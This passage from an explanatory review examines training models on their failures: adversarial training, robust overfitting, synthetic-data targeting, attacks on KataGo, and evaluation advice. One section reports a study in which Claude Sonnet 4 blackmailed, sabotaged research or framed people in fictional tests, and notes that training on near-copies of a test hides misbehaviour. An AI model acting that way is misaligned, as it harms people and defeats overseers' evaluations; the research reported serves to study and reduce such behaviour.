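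An obvious remedy is to add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers to the targeted data. If half the training prompts containing "kill" get a helpful answer, the word alone no longer predicts a refusal, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence. HAT does something similar for images, adding examples that stop the class boundary from moving too far. The proportion of look-alikes needs tuning, like any mixing ratio, because too many could teach the model to answer requests it should refuse. *Rainbow Teaming* did not include such examples, so it offers no evidence on how well this works.

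### Weakness profiles

Developers also use failures to improve ordinary skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (July 2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues found that when a model trains on questions it wrote itself, untargeted questions can widen the gap between its strong and weak skills. After such training, Llama-3-8B seemed better at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak.

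Their system, KITE, therefore starts by estimating which skills a model lacks. A language model tags every training question with the skills needed to answer it. The diagnosis assumes that a model with all the required skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and that a model lacking any of them answers correctly 10% of the time.

Suppose a model fails a question that needs both algebra and scheduling, and there is initially a 50% chance that it has mastered each skill. The failure lowers both chances to 36%. If the model then gets a pure scheduling question right, the chance for scheduling rises to 83% and the chance for algebra falls to 17%, because weak algebra is now the more likely reason for the failure. In a simple count of failures, the first question would have counted equally against both skills.

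Each round then has three more steps.

1. The model writes 2,000 new questions aimed at its weak skills.
2. It answers each question ten times. KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, drops the fifth of the questions with the most disagreement and the fifth with the least, and selects 500 from the rest.
3. GPT-5-mini checks the answers, and training restarts from the original model with all the human and synthetic data so far.

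Dropping the easiest and hardest questions follows the same reasoning as searching for moderate errors in models of liquid water. Questions that are far too hard for the model may teach it as little as easy ones. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions after five rounds.

| Model | Before | Human data only | Untargeted questions | Weakness profiles only | KITE |
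|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 59.2% |

The untargeted questions are the most useful control because they are equal in number and pass through the same checker. They did worse than no synthetic data, while KITE beat the human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The weakness-profile column comes from CDS, an earlier method that has no uncertainty filter and only matched the human data. But profiles seem necessary, because without them KITE's average on Llama-3-8B fell to 43.2%, slightly below the model's average before training.

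These differences are small. Luo and colleagues do not claim a significant gain on GPQA, the hardest of the four sets, where a single question is worth half a point. They report each score as an average of three runs, yet every score on the 500 MATH questions is a multiple of 0.2 points, as a single run would give. Averages of three runs would usually fall between those multiples. If the table shows single runs, the most convincing evidence is that KITE came first on all five models. The researchers also did not repeat the skill diagnosis after KITE training, so it is unclear whether the gains came from improvement in the weak skills.

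### Contrasting variants of a failure

A weakness profile identifies a skill the model lacks, but not when the model shouldn't use it. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) address this by writing four kinds of variant for each type of failure. In one case, a program had to name the actor who played Marty McFly and answered "Michael J. Fox", but the expected answer was his full name, Michael Andrew Fox.

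| Variant | New question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the correction still applies | Another actor's full name | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Negative: it does not apply | The professional name of an actress, given her birth name | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Boundary: one detail changes | The same actor's professional name | Michael J. Fox |
| Stress: distractors added | A musician's full name, among articles on other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

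A model trained only on the positive variants might learn to give full names every time. The negative and boundary variants guard against this, as harmless look-alikes would in safety training. A second agent checks that every new example is correct and tests the intended failure.

Most of the experiments leave the model's weights unchanged and use the examples to improve its instructions. Averaged over eight benchmarks, searching for better instructions raised the score from 55.7% to 64.2%. Adding synthetic examples based on random training items lowered it to 62.4%. Basing them on recorded failures raised it to 68.2%, and using the four variants raised it to 72.2%. This is good evidence for targeting and for contrast, though the system was choosing instructions rather than training a network.

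Yuan and Qian also trained the weights on the same examples with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. With 100 training steps in each case, adding the examples raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on questions that need several documents, from 69% to 73% on labelling financial terms, and from 43% to 51% on Chinese legal questions. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test items per dataset. With so few items, any one of these gains could be chance, but the rise in all three makes a real gain more likely.

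This part of the study has no run with an equal number of random synthetic examples, so it cannot separate the effect of targeting failures from the effect of adding data. It also tests each model only on the task it was trained for, so the results would not show any loss of skill on other tasks.

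## Whether the gains extend to failures nobody searched for

Training on failures may fix only the kinds of failure that the search can find, and clean accuracy can fall as much as if it had fixed other kinds too. A developer who tests the retrained model with the attack used in training, as Roy, Chakraborty and Alam did for Burgers' equation, sees only the improvement. The gains may not carry over to new inputs, to other kinds of attack, or even to a fresh search of the same kind against the retrained model.

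### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks seldom get worse on test data when they train for longer, but adversarially trained ones often do. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust error on test images reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried.

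| Dataset | Attack limit | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Plain PGD training with early stopping did as well as TRADES, whose published robust error of 43.4% also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They conclude that early stopping alone can match nearly all the reported gains of newer methods over PGD training. They chose the best checkpoint using the test images, so the lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic.

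Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and two ways of distorting or blending the training images. None did significantly better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images did better at some checkpoints, but results varied widely between them.

Later methods have narrowed the gap between the best and final checkpoints. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends the network's weights with those from the previous pass through the data, which leaves almost no gap. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than the best of four older methods on three datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) removes the gap by giving the attack a different objective from the training loss. But the older methods do about as well with early stopping, so the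 new objective makes training more stable without making the best network much more robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is also much milder when the attack is limited to 2/255 rather than 8/255.

### Meeting a different attack

Robust overfitting concerns new images under the attack used in training, but a change of attack can do far more damage. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against an ℓ2 attack, then fine-tuned it on three others in turn, including a spatial attack, which shifts parts of the image slightly, and a recolouring attack, which changes its colours. The last column below gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

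| Latest attack in training | Clean | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Spatial | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

The first network's robust accuracy is 69.7% against the attack it trained on and 2.1% against the spatial attack. Fine-tuning fixes that weakness, but two rounds later the network is almost as vulnerable to the spatial attack as before. By the end the network has trained on all four attacks, yet at least one of them succeeds on 97.5% of images.

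Continuing to train on the older attacks prevents much of this forgetting. When Dai and colleagues trained on whichever known attack was worst for each image, the network classified 36.0% of images correctly under all four attacks. Its clean accuracy was 83.6%, 7.5 points below the first network's.

Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's raw class scores. A network trained with this penalty on only ℓ2 attacks reached 48.2% accuracy against the unseen spatial attack and lost only 1.7 points of clean accuracy, but training took twice as long. To justify the penalty, they prove that the difference in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances that the attacks move the scores, plus a sampling error. That sum includes the distance for the unseen attack, which training can't shrink, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that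 the penalty will help.

A broader test with 12 attacks and half the penalty weight gave a much smaller benefit. The share of images that survived every attack rose from 0.1% to 5.9%. A similar penalty on random noise, which involves no search, raised it to 6.2%. The noise penalty also cut accuracy against the ℓ2 attack from 70.0% to 66.7% and often did harm when used in fine-tuning. Still, a developer who tried only the searched version would have credited the search with a gain that random noise also produces.

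Training against one attack can protect a model against some variations of it but not others. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of which were covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not masks in new colours. Six people did not have this difficulty, and averaged over 93% even with the most opaque masks.

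Work from 2026 shows the same pattern. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reports that networks trained for one attack strength do substantially worse at others, and that a single network given the strength as an extra input does better. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a defence that cleans each image before classifying it. After tuning on ℓ∞ attacks alone, the defence kept 70.2% accuracy on SVHN under an ℓ2 attack. But both attacks change pixel values, so this is an easier test than moving from pixel changes to spatial shifts.

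### The Go experiments

Go should be a favourable case for training on failures because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and good play doesn't conflict in principle with robust play. But in earlier research, an opponent that loses to human amateurs beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect.

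Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already retrained the program by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-picked ring positions. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new program, using only 8% as much computation as the defence had used, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

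They then ran the whole loop themselves for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. The final program beat every attacker it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games, but it did much worse against opponents it had not trained against. The table shows how often various attackers won. More search per move makes the defending program stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

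| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
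| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different architecture | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained attacker had never seen the intermediate versions of the program and used less than 5% as much computation as the defence. The nine rounds did give some protection, since the attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched further. The convolutional networks that most Go programs use do not explain the weakness, because a program built on a vision transformer had it too (last row).

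KataGo's developer offers a better explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the study. Rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them, in the groups around them and in many other ways, so the number of distinct situations is enormous. These situations are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about one doesn't carry over well to others. Each attacker stops after finding one or two flaws, because those are enough to win. Nine rounds of attack therefore cover only a handful of the possible situations.

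The gift attack instead relies on a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to recapture, but the rule forbids the recapture. The developer estimates that the rule makes no difference in 99.9% of positions, so the network has probably learned to ignore it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more varied set of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on two methods of this kind, League and PSRO, in the fighting game Street Fighter. Both made the trained players harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. For Go, the latest evidence is only anecdotal. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, the champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat top programs by deliberately playing absurd moves, even after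 giving the program a nine-stone head start.

### When failures become harder to find

Three of the nine defended versions of KataGo seemed fairly safe because the attackers trained against them won few games. The ninth attacker later beat all three, even when those versions searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, and that the three versions were no more robust than the last version.

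A search can also become slower because training has removed the failures it reaches most easily. Suppose a model has 100 equally common kinds of failure and the search can reach ten of them. If training fixes nine of those ten, the search takes ten times as long to find a failure, but the model still has 91% of its original failures. The rising search times for road scenes could therefore reflect a large or a small improvement.

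Alternatively, the defence may have disabled the search without fixing any failures. Rice and colleagues list several defences that seemed to work because they hid the gradients that attacks follow. Stronger attacks later broke them. Geometry-aware reweighting had the same problem.

If failures take longer to find, an attacker who uses the same method will also have to search longer, which may deter some attackers. Angluin's test on random draws supports a firmer claim about accidental failures. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly drawn ordinary inputs, its error rate on such inputs is probably below 0.1%.

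### Teaching reasons instead of answers

With language models, developers have more control over what a failure example teaches, because the example can include an explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

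| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the model declining to misbehave in situations very similar to the test, but they barely helped. Examples in which the model also discussed its values worked much better.

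In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks it through, so the data is quite unlike the test. Training on it worked as well on the test as training on the largest set of near-copies, with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on audits of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

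Most of the gain on the test came from the quality of the answers, so a distant topic is not enough by itself. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test fell only to 19%. Other material unlike the test also helped. In a separate experiment, documents about the same written account, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This kind of improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

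Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test is risky because it lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour without doing much to reduce misbehaviour in general. The developer then loses a way of detecting the problem. A test can show whether a gain is general only if the training data differ substantially from it.

### A sound evaluation

An evaluation has to separate a general improvement from the narrower gains described above. This takes five measures.

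1. **Search again, against the retrained model.** The old failures show only whether training fixed those particular examples. In *Rainbow Teaming*, a new search still drew many unsafe answers after the old prompts had almost stopped working. The new search should have at least as large a budget as the first and should start from several different points, since one attacker can get stuck. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a standard checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which also recommends adapting the attack to the defence, using attacks of different kinds and checking that each has converged. For game-playing agents, *GARIP* (2026) trains a new opponent against a frozen copy of the agent and reports how often the opponent wins.

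2. **Use an attack that played no part in training.** Otherwise the result may apply only to one threat model. AutoAttack doesn't meet this requirement for a network trained with PGD under the same limit, because it searches the same set of changes more thoroughly. A spatial attack would.

3. **Train a control on random new examples.** The control should get the same number of examples, with equally good labels, and the same amount of training. If it improves as much as the model trained on failures, the search added nothing.

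4. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast form of adversarial training that collapses in half its runs, so a single run has an even chance of looking excellent. The remedy it proposes survived all four of its runs. A method that still collapsed half the time would do that once in sixteen attempts, so four runs are encouraging but not conclusive. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game agents of nearly equal strength differed by 28 points against newly trained opponents, but it trained only one opponent per agent.

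5. **Compare clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained model.** A comparison between two robust models hides whatever accuracy both have lost. The ordinary model should have the same architecture, data and training time, which *VanillaBench* could not ensure.

The developer should choose the checkpoint and the mixing ratio using separate validation data, then run these tests once. Here are some invented results, averaged over several seeds.

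| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the old failures | Accuracy under a new search | Accuracy under an unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Plus random examples | 95% | 20% | 8% | 15% |
| Plus targeted examples | 90% | 95% | 20% | 14% |

The ordinary model scores 0% on the old failures by definition, because the search kept only inputs that it got wrong. Almost any retrained model, including the control, will get some of them right, so the targeted model's 95% is weak evidence of its robustness. Under a new search, the targeted model is 15 points better than the ordinary model, and random examples account for 3 of those points. Under the unseen attack, it does no better than the control. The developer has given up 5 points of clean accuracy for 12 points of protection against one kind of attack, which may be worthwhile if the model will face that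 attack.
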